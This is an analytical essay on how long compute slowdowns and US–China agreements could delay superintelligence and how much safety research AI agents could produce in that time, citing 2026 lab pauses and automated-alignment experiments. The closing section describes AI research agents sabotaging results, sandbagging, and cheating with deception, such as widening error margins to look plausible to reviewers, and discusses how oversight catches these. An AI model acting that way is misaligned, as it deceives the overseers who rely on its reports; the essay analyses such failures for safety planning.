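The time a slowdown adds depends on how far away superintelligence was when it began. A sixfold slowdown adds five years if superintelligence was a year away, but five months if it was a month away. A separate calculation, which also uses the AI Futures Project's software figures, gives the same pattern for an attack that destroys 90% of the leading company's computing power and damages the chip supply chain. An early attack delays superintelligence by about seven and a half years, while an attack just before the end of the final training run delays it by about six months.

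A uniform cut also takes chips away from safety research. If safety research depends on chips as much as capability research does, a tenfold cut makes it 2.5 times slower. But researchers would have six times as long before each new level of capability, so they would still get 2.4 times as much done. If the slowdown were only fourfold, they would get about 1.7 times as much done. Governments would gain a lot from being able to tell the two kinds of research apart, because they could then exempt safety research from the cut and give it the full benefit of the extra time.

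### Stopping growth without taking chips away

Governments may find it easier to stop the number of chips from growing than to remove most of them. In the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, AIs take over programming at the leading company in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. One of the project's forecasters simulated stopping growth in computing power for training and experiments at two different dates.

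| When growth stops | AIs take over programming | From then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in computing power at the start of 2029 makes the last stretch before superintelligence, which then arrives around 2035, about three times slower. Stopping it two years earlier delays superintelligence to 2044 or later. The earlier stop adds more delay because computing power for experiments roughly triples each year, so two more years of growth would give the companies about nine times as many chips for the rest of the slowdown.

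The forecaster also worked out roughly why the early freeze slows progress fourfold. About 70% of the yearly growth in research effort comes from having more chips for experiments. Without that growth, software progress falls gradually towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the first twelve years. Training runs also stop getting bigger, which removes roughly half of the remaining progress and leaves about a quarter of what there would have been without the freeze.

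Others in the same discussion expected a slowdown to buy less time. One thought the world already had enough chips for AIs far beyond human ability in most respects, and that ending all chip production would multiply the remaining time by between 1.3 and 3. Another pointed out that a limit on chips slows progress without stopping it, because work that needs a data centre today will eventually fit on one machine. The best reply was that people who already had the method for building such AIs, and could study it for years, would find a way to run it in a single data centre, but that discovering the method with so little hardware would be much harder. A limit on chips could therefore work well until somebody finds the method, and less well after that.

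The results for a freeze and a cut can be roughly combined. Suppose an agreement cuts chips to a tenth when AIs take over programming. With a freeze alone, superintelligence would take between 1.33 and 4 years. If the cut makes progress six times slower, that becomes 8 to 24 years. With the fourfold slowdown from the rough check above, it becomes about 5 to 16 years. Even 5 years is a lot of time for safety research, provided the agreement lasts.

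### How much depends on chips

All these results assume that AI researchers can make only limited progress without enough chips for experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, a company that adds AI programmers but no more chips for experiments can raise its research effort at most 15-fold, however many programmers it adds.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and assume that only chips matter. They measure capability by the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the AI completes successfully half the time. Time horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, as did the computing power that companies used for research and training.

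Their software equation is much like the one above. In it, when chips grow steadily, software grows at a fixed fraction of the chips' growth rate. The time horizon depends on both, so its growth rate is also proportional to that of chips. If chips grow half as fast, the time horizon does too.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. If the theory is right, doubling the computation should multiply the time horizon by the same factor at every size and in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its training data. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only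 two families and the gains may level off for the largest models.

They then applied the theory to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. AIs that succeed at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AIs that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. The dates extend a trend that ended in 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates.

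Under this theory, if hardware stopped growing altogether, software would keep improving, but ever more slowly, without settling at a new steady rate. This makes a hardware freeze look very effective, but the theory assumes there will be no software-driven intelligence explosion, the scenario that most worries the AI Futures Project. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only until such an explosion starts. Anyone who thinks one is likely, as Forethought does, should treat the seven-year delay as the high end of what a hardware freeze could buy, and shouldn't rely on a freeze alone.

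Their example also needs no agreement, since the slowdown comes from OpenAI's own plans. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, expects a similar slowdown because larger purchases of computing power take longer to arrange. They require new data centres, then new power stations and finally new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. When it made this estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power. On the old trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, and the delays move that to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that strong political backing or automated construction could shorten the delays.

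If the chip supply is going to grow more slowly anyway, a freeze adds less time than it seems to, since part of the delay would have happened without it. *AI 2040*, by contrast, relies on hardware growing about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. If factories can't be built that fast, the plan will have fewer AI researchers than intended, but also less hardware that could speed up AI progress if the slowdown ended.

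### How long an agreement would hold

Larsen's figure of a decade assumes that the United States and China stick to their agreement, and the AI Futures Project gives that about an even chance. That estimate applies only if the plan happens, and Friedman notes that its individual authors give it just a 3 to 15% chance.

If an agreement has a 50% chance of lasting ten years and its risk of collapse is the same every year, that risk is 6.7% a year. A planned ten-year agreement would then last 7.2 years on average, counting those that run their full term, and planning for a longer one would raise that average surprisingly little.

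| Planned length | Chance of lasting that long | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 4.2 years |
| 10 years | 50% | 7.2 years |
| 20 years | 25% | 10.8 years |
| 30 years | 13% | 12.6 years |
| No planned end | 0% | 14.4 years |

This is a serious problem for a halt meant to last decades. At this level of risk, doubling the planned length from ten years to twenty makes the halt last only 3.6 years longer on average. MIRI could reply that its halt would be simpler to run and leave less to argue about, so its yearly risk should be lower. If the risk were half as large, a thirty-year halt would last about 19 years on average.

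The averages also don't show when the time is gained. On the same assumptions, an agreement that starts in 2030 gains 4.2 years over its first five but only 3 over its last five. The plan in *AI 2040* needs the last five years most, because most of its safety research comes from the expert-level AIs it has after about 2035.

The risk of failure might not be constant, though. If every failure came in the second year, a ten-year plan would last 6 years on average, and if every failure came in the eighth, it would last 9. Arms control agreements have failed both early and late. Astral Codex Ten points to the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for a few decades until the war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI agreement would have to survive changes of government, which the Iran deal did not, and rapid changes in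 the technology it regulates.

The project's odds of failure also include agreements that are badly weakened but still in force. Such an agreement might still slow AI development, so 7.2 years may be too low an estimate of how long some kind of slowdown would last.

An agreement can also fail while both governments say they are keeping it. One AI Futures Project author estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and a co-author thinks an American one could probably divert a similar share. The co-author estimates a chance of about 20% over ten years that a secret project overtakes AI development under the agreement, or gets close enough to force the members to abandon it. By the co-author's rough estimate, an open breakdown is the larger danger overall because it is much more likely, though it would be slightly less bad than a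 secret project winning.

If the two risks were independent, only 40% of agreements would survive ten years, and the average would fall to about 6.5 years. They are probably correlated, since a government that suspected a secret project would be more likely to leave.

*Astral Codex Ten* reports the project's estimate that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips inspectors can't trace would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. The formula for a compute cut gives a rough check on this. Suppose that without an agreement the leading company would have had a quarter of the world's chips. A secret project with 1.5% would have about a seventeenth as many and would be six to nine times slower. It would take at least 8 to 12 years to get from automated programming to superintelligence, instead of 1.33. With only 0.5% of the world's chips, it would take at least 15 to 28 years.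 So the estimate looks reasonable if the secret project has to find its own algorithms. Under *AI 2040*, it could copy most of them from public records and would then go faster than the formula suggests.

Some of the delay can outlast the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new advanced chip factory four to five. If governments ban the construction of both, as Davidson proposes, and the ban collapses, companies will still have to wait for the new chips. Limits on software don't create this extra delay, because a company can start using a forbidden algorithm on the day the agreement ends. A plan like *AI 2040* doesn't create it either, unless governments really do destroy the extra chips.

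### What companies did in 2026

No government has yet agreed to a slowdown like the ones in these plans, but several companies have stopped parts of their own work. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared the industry's mood to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

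OpenAI had announced the day before that it had suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after a security incident in July. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The suspension covered training that prepared OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

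OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. It began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models.

OpenAI spent those eleven days mainly on security. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. The company fixed them, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to monitor systems and shut them down. This is a small, real example of AIs doing safety work during a pause. The work was also easy to check, because each attempt to get out clearly succeeds or fails. Eleven days would be far too short for research whose results people would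 need to debate.

Outsiders can't fully confirm how well the repairs worked. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood had found in a separate review earlier in the year. But the two groups had not verified those fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and better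 protection against theft than it could then provide.

Anthropic's delay covers only part of its work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. He says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

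The staff transfer may matter more than the delay. A hundred people working on safety for a year do a hundred person-years of work. To get as much from a six-week pause, a company would need nearly 870 people working on safety the whole time. The transfer yields that much only if the people who moved stay in safety after January and are good at the new work. A company could also transfer them without pausing, though sparing them would presumably be harder while it was preparing a big training run.

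### How much one company can gain alone

A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If its nearest rival is three weeks behind, a six-week pause delays the frontier by only three weeks.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, one American company could delay the frontier by a few months at most, and all of them acting together could delay it by up to a year. Greenblatt's Plan C allows a similar amount of time, two to nine months. The pauses of 2026 lasted less than two months.

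Pausing also costs money and weakens a company's competitive position. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading on the Nasdaq, so it now has public shareholders who may object if a later delay lasts much longer. Both companies have shown that they can stop a major part of their work for a few weeks and say so publicly, which is more than many people would have predicted, but neither has shown that it would accept a pause of several months while a rival kept going.

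Anthropic and OpenAI both want rules that bind their competitors too. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called for guardrails alongside the delay and that OpenAI made a similar appeal the same day. Amodei argues that only a law can make sure every company complies. He proposes, among other things, that companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, not only before release. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous.

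OpenAI proposes a moving cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Regulators would raise the cap as safety techniques improved, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step. The cap resembles the rising ceiling in *AI 2040*, but it would apply only above human level, about where that ceiling stops.

To set a pace, regulators also need a way to measure it. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time and has asked other companies to do the same, so that perplexity can serve as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It reflects both more chips and better algorithms, whereas a limit on training computation doesn't account for better algorithms. But the numbers would be comparable only if companies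 tested their models on the same text. Perplexity in pretraining also wouldn't capture what a model gains later from reinforcement learning or more time to reason, so a company could meet a limit on it and still make its AIs much more capable.

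## How much safety research AI labour produces in that time

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap treats research as the product of labour, computing power and judgement. Labour covers reading, programming and running experiments. Computing power limits how many experiments can be run in a month, and researchers need judgement to choose good questions and interpret the results. AIs can supply enormous amounts of labour if there are chips to run them on. But ten times the labour produces less than ten times the research, because computing power and judgement don't grow with it.

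Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of the loss. If a share s of a job can't go any faster and AIs do the rest f times as fast, then for the whole job

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / f)

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments or for somebody's decision, AIs that do everything else 100 times as fast make the whole project about 9 times as fast. AIs that work 1,000 times as fast make it 9.9 times as fast, and no AI can make it more than 10 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this problem, because its AI model, Claude, writes so much code that human code review has become the slowest step.

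Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, so the thousandth copy adds less than the tenth. The diagram of Greenblatt's argument for an early handoff allows for such losses. It includes a guess that going from 1,000 people to 100,000 AIs would speed up the work only 10- to 20-fold. The AIs would also think about 50 times as fast as people, and working around the clock would multiply that by three. Together, these factors give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, but they cover only labour. The diagram also expresses doubt that any number of AIs would be enough if they were noticeably worse than people at conceptual reasoning, because that work can't be cut into pieces small enough for them.

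### From faster AI research to faster safety research

The roadmap predicts that AIs will speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety researchers are more confused about what they are looking for and find it harder to check their results. But safety research probably gains more from extra labour, relative to extra chips, than capabilities research does.

One estimate in the roadmap, apparently Greenblatt's, turns this into a rule of thumb:

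safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

When AIs speed up AI research labour threefold, which is about where the roadmap's second phase begins, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast. At 15-fold, which Greenblatt associates with AIs that are better programmers than any person, it goes about 5 times as fast. Between those two points, he expects safety research to go about 3 times as fast on average. Beyond 15-fold, he expects it to fall somewhat further behind, partly because people will have to supervise the AIs more carefully.

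Larsen's interval for the minimum handoff capability ran from a 5-fold to a 100-fold speed-up of AI research. Under the rule, safety research would then go between 2.6 and 16 times as fast. The exponent of 0.6 is a judgement, though, and it matters a lot at the upper end. With an exponent of 0.4, a 100-fold speed-up of AI research would make safety research only 6 times as fast, and with 0.8, 40 times as fast.

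### Human-speed years gained and needed

Multiplying the length of a slowdown by the speed-up gives the amount of research in human-speed years.

| Length of slowdown | 2-fold speed-up | 5-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 years | 6 | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 years | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |

One co-author of *AI 2040* thinks it might take hundreds to thousands of human-speed years to understand alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes. Ten years of research at 10 times human speed gives 100 human-speed years, which doesn't quite reach the bottom of that range. Fitting 300 human-speed years into a decade takes a 30-fold speed-up, and fitting in 3,000 takes a 300-fold speed-up. By Greenblatt's rule, AIs would have to speed up AI research in general about 290-fold before safety research went 30 times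 as fast.

In the early-handoff diagram, there is less work to do and much less time to do it. If a rival is three months from an intelligence explosion and the work would take people 25 to 125 years, the AIs have to do it 100 to 500 times as fast as people. Under Greenblatt's rule, even a 100-fold speed-up of safety research would require a general speed-up of more than 2,000-fold. But the rule may be too pessimistic for this case, because human checking is one of the things that slow safety research down, and the early handoff would drop most of it.

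These estimates of how much research it takes to align a superintelligence are all guesses, because nobody has done it. They range from 25 years of work by the human field to several thousand. The unit is also vague, because the field is small and a year of its work would include more research if it grew.

The table also holds the speed-up constant, which is wrong for a plan like *AI 2040*, where the AIs get better during the slowdown. As an invented example, suppose safety research goes 3 times as fast for the first five years and 30 times as fast for the next five. The decade then yields 165 years of research at human speed, 150 of them in the second half. If the agreement collapsed halfway through, only about a tenth of the research would have been done.

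### Problems with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that AIs can already do some safety research on their own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of AI agents try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), lying under pressure and revealing private information. Two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations and the agents ran on an Anthropic model, so the paper is partly a laboratory's report on its own product, though the code is public.

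Each team had five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) and rejected any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The agents could read each other's results and keep trying for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

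On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and reduced misbehaviour in almost all of an auditing tool's simulated conversations with the models. But the improvements were partial. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

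For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and kept the best one, while the people never found out how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A second attempt might have fixed some of these failures.

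The agents may also not have got more done per hour of work than the people did. If all five agents in a team were busy throughout, they put in about 32 hours between them before they beat the best human idea. The people put in at most about 34 hours per problem. But the agents were much cheaper. Leaving out the cost of the chips for training, their 32 hours cost about $130 at $4 an hour, while the people's 34 hours cost up to $5,100 at $150 an hour. A great deal of this kind of work could therefore be affordable in a slowdown with plenty of chips.

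Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. From this, they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This applies only after people have chosen the problem and built the benchmarks, which is a large part of the guidance a junior researcher normally gets.

The agents' ideas overlapped a lot. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. The scores still rose, and the agents sometimes switched when another technique worked better. Sharing results seemed to help. When the agents couldn't read each other's findings, they closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

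A smaller experiment is closer to what a company would do during a slowdown. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% in an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, which covered only the ten known problems, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of AI work can nearly replace a company's alignment training.

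The agents made progress quickly because each test took half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. An agent that runs 30 tests in sequence needs 15 hours if each takes half an hour, but 30 weeks if each takes a week, which is most of the time available under Plan C. More copies could run tests in parallel if there were enough chips, but they couldn't learn from a result before it arrived.

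### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a very different result. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how language models' personas work and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. An agent spent six days on each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips, and wrote a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded it as they would a conference submission.

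The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, though, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to those of the original researchers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them when the tests failed, and retreated to less interesting claims. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

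Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so neither had run short of labour or computing power. They lacked judgement about when a question was settled and when to start again. More copies of the agents would probably have produced more papers of the same kind. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time wouldn't have changed the main result either, although more reasoning at each step did improve the work.

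In a second attempt at the data question, GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own software for running agents. It failed in a similar way, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money testing different hypotheses, so it scaled up its best idea late and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It did find a realistic dataset, which the first agent had used only for a few final checks.

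AI reviewers that read the drafts noticed many of the flaws that human graders later criticised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to the reviews mostly by adding caveats. If AIs can recognise bad research before they can avoid producing it, developers could use their reviews to train better AI researchers. But the reviewers saw only bad papers, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised a good one.

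Two papers are very little evidence, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that several of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Most importantly for a slowdown, they didn't test what a person could do in the same six days. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and most people would probably fail to write a good NeurIPS paper in a week. The experiment therefore shows that the agents couldn't do the research alone, but it doesn't measure how much they would speed up a researcher who corrected their choices every few hours.

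Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They would also like to test Anthropic's Fable 5, but Anthropic has limited what that model can do in advanced AI research. A company could use an unrestricted version internally during a slowdown, so outside tests may understate how much research its AI can do.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published more favourable figures about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AIs get the code and data behind a published paper and have to reproduce its results. AIs succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful for safety research, but the result is already known.

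According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with its Mythos Preview model. If that counts as a fourfold speed-up of research labour, Greenblatt's rule gives a 2.3-fold speed-up for safety research. But people may misjudge their own output, and doing four times as much work doesn't necessarily mean the company learns four times as fast.

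The same article reports that Anthropic tested judgement by comparing the next step an AI proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is some evidence against the view that research will depend on human judgement for long. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents were also reasonably good at small corrections. Their mistakes were about whether to abandon a whole approach, and a comparison of single steps could easily miss such mistakes.

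OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models' safety doesn't mention this.

None of these measures separates safety research from the rest of AI research. Most of what the companies count is probably engineering, which safety researchers also need, so some of the gain should carry over to safety work.

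### The slow part of safety research

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, suggests why the same model can do so well on one kind of research and so badly on another. Africa works at the UK government's AI Security Institute and graded one of the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. He expects AIs to take over a research task sooner if people can check the result easily, specify the task clearly and get feedback quickly. It also helps if there are many examples to train on and the task doesn't combine many fields. Chen and colleagues' problems had most of these features, partly because the researchers designed them that way.

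In March 2026, Africa expected AIs to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He was much less optimistic about AIs helping to turn a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers would have to define deceptive alignment exactly enough to write a test for it and be confident that it tests the right thing. He expected roughly a twofold improvement in this work, from AIs that suggest definitions for people to judge, and no sudden change within 18 months. He thought AIs would take over the choice of research directions last.

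Africa thinks most of his own team's projects are stuck at this point, and says the team hasn't yet found the right precise questions for three of the five. His evidence comes largely from conversations with researchers, and he calls the quantitative evidence thin. He also allows that AIs might get good research taste from better reasoning and a wide search, in which case this kind of work could speed up suddenly.

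Given his twofold figure, the total depends heavily on how much of the work is conceptual. Suppose AIs do the conceptual part of safety research twice as fast as people and the technical part 100 times as fast. (The 100 is invented, as are the shares of work below.) If half of the work is conceptual, AIs do the whole 3.9 times as fast, and a ten-year slowdown yields 39 years of research at human speed. If a quarter is conceptual, it yields about 75 years, and if a tenth is, about 170. When half is conceptual, making the technical part infinitely fast would raise the total only from 39 to 40 years, while doubling the speed of the conceptual part would raise it to 77.

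Improving AIs' conceptual work is therefore very valuable, but developers need examples to train and test them on. The roadmap suggests asking AIs to rediscover unpublished results from groups that work on the theory of AI safety, or giving a model only what people knew in 2005 and seeing whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. Kirgis and colleagues have already run a test of the first kind, and their experiment shows how difficult this is. It had only two questions, each of which came from months of human research and took an expert days to grade.

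Some safety problems have no test, because nobody has seen them yet or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother writing one. Chen and colleagues say that their agents would have no target on such problems. They also cite Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that people are bad at judging, because errors go unnoticed.

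In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors agrees that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. The author's main answer is that Plan A would give many people access to roughly human-level AIs for years, and that they would hopefully make progress on the problem in that time. A company following Plan C has two to nine months. If its AIs still only doubled the speed of conceptual work, it would get 4 to 18 months' worth of that work.

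## When the research can be trusted

Extra time and fast AI researchers do little for safety if people can't tell which results to act on. A wrong result can be worse than none, because a developer may rely on it when training the next, more dangerous model.

### Four ways to be misled

Suppose a company asks an AI whether a new training method stops models from lying, and the AI reports that it does. The report could mislead in four ways.

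| Problem | What really happened | Does the AI need hidden aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | The AI found that the method fails and concealed it | Yes |
| Deliberate underperformance | The AI could have found a much better method but held back | Yes |
| Work shaped to win approval | The AI ran many tests and reported the ones its graders would like | No |
| Honest error | The models had learned to recognise the test, and the AI didn't notice | No |

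Supervision probably works best against sabotage. A saboteur has to leave a flaw, and people or other AIs can look for it. Developers can also tell a model to sabotage some work and count how often they catch it. Rare sabotage is the hardest to catch. If an AI spoils one of a thousand results and people check a hundred at random, they will miss it nine times out of ten. If it spoils ten, they will examine at least one of them about two times in three.

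An AI that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, produces work that is correct but worse than it could have been. People notice only if they know what the AI is capable of. They can give it problems whose best solutions they already know, but an AI that recognises such a problem can do well on it and hold back elsewhere. Sandbagging in research wastes some of the slowdown, but it is more dangerous in tests of a model's abilities, because developers who underestimate a model may run it under safeguards that are too weak.

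Even an AI with no long-term plans can shape its work to please whoever grades it if its training rewarded that. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour that METR analysed involved deception, and five of those could have fooled a user who looked closely. Anthropic documented one case in which an agent cheated to reach a result and then widened its margin of error to make it "look plausible" to reviewers. Closer supervision helps only if it goes beyond what the AI's training rewarded. If the people who check the work also supply the verdicts used in training, the AI can learn what they tend to miss.

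Even if every AI sincerely tried to help, they would still make mistakes. A second AI may not catch them, especially if it is a copy of the first and makes the same ones, so agreement among ten copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. A company that had somehow proved its AIs weren't scheming could stop worrying about sabotage and sandbagging, but it would still have to check for approval-seeking and honest mistakes.

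### What would justify relying on a result

People can re-run some kinds of research, such as experiments that come with their code and data, or proofs that a program can verify. Before relying on such a result, they should have someone other than the AI repeat it on data the AI has never seen, with a scoring program the AI can't alter. Chen and colleagues met part of this standard by testing the winning methods from their automated experiments on a hidden benchmark.

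When re-running a test takes little effort, the AI doesn't need to be right often. If one proposed method in a hundred works and each test takes an hour, a hundred hours of testing will find about one good method, and the 99 bad ones do no harm. In the discussion of *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI*, the author agrees that this favours some areas of safety research, including AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities, over others.

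But repeating an experiment confirms only the number. In the example of the training method, a second run would give the same good score, because the models would recognise the test again. Experts still have to judge what a result means, including whether the test measures lying and whether an experiment rules out other explanations.

For work like this, developers need both the experts' approval and evidence that the experts can catch flaws. They could give the experts a mix of sound papers and papers with planted flaws, without saying who or what wrote them, and count how many flaws they miss. Kirgis and colleagues' graders rejected two weak papers that they knew an AI had written, which is little evidence of how well they would judge a persuasive one.

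Some invented numbers show how much the experts' accuracy matters. Suppose 10% of an AI's papers are seriously wrong, and the experts reject 80% of the wrong papers and 10% of the sound ones. About 2.4% of the papers they accept will then be wrong. If a developer relies on 20 accepted papers and the errors are independent, there is a nearly 40% chance that at least one is wrong. If the AI has learned to write for these experts and they reject only 40% of its wrong papers, that chance rises to about 76%.

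Finally, no one can yet test some claims, such as the claim that a method that keeps an expert-level AI honest will also keep a superintelligence honest. Experts disagree about such claims, and the decisive experiment would be to build the superintelligence. Researchers can sometimes find a narrower question they can test, but Africa expects AIs to speed up that kind of work only about twofold. Until they find one, the main reason to believe an AI's answer is trust in that AI.

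### What checking costs

Human checking holds research back just as waiting for experiments does, so Amdahl's law applies again. With h as the share of the research cycle that needs people, and AIs doing the rest s times as fast,

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

The following figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured h for safety research.

| Share that needs people (h) | Speed-up with AIs 50 times as fast | Speed-up with AIs 500 times as fast |
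|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 34 | 83 |
| 0% | 50 | 500 |

If AIs work 50 times as fast as people, a six-month pause yields about 4 years' worth of research at human speed when people are needed for a tenth of the research cycle, and about 17 years' worth when they are needed for a hundredth. Making the AIs another ten times faster hardly helps if people are still needed for a tenth of the cycle.

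The person who made the early-handoff diagram guessed that people with AI help might supervise ten times as much work as they could do themselves, but not a hundred times. If supervising work takes a tenth as long as doing it, h is around 10%, so the speed-up would be closer to 8.5 than to 34. This share must also vary a lot between kinds of research. It could be close to zero for experiments that a program scores, and half or more for conceptual work that takes as long to check as to do.

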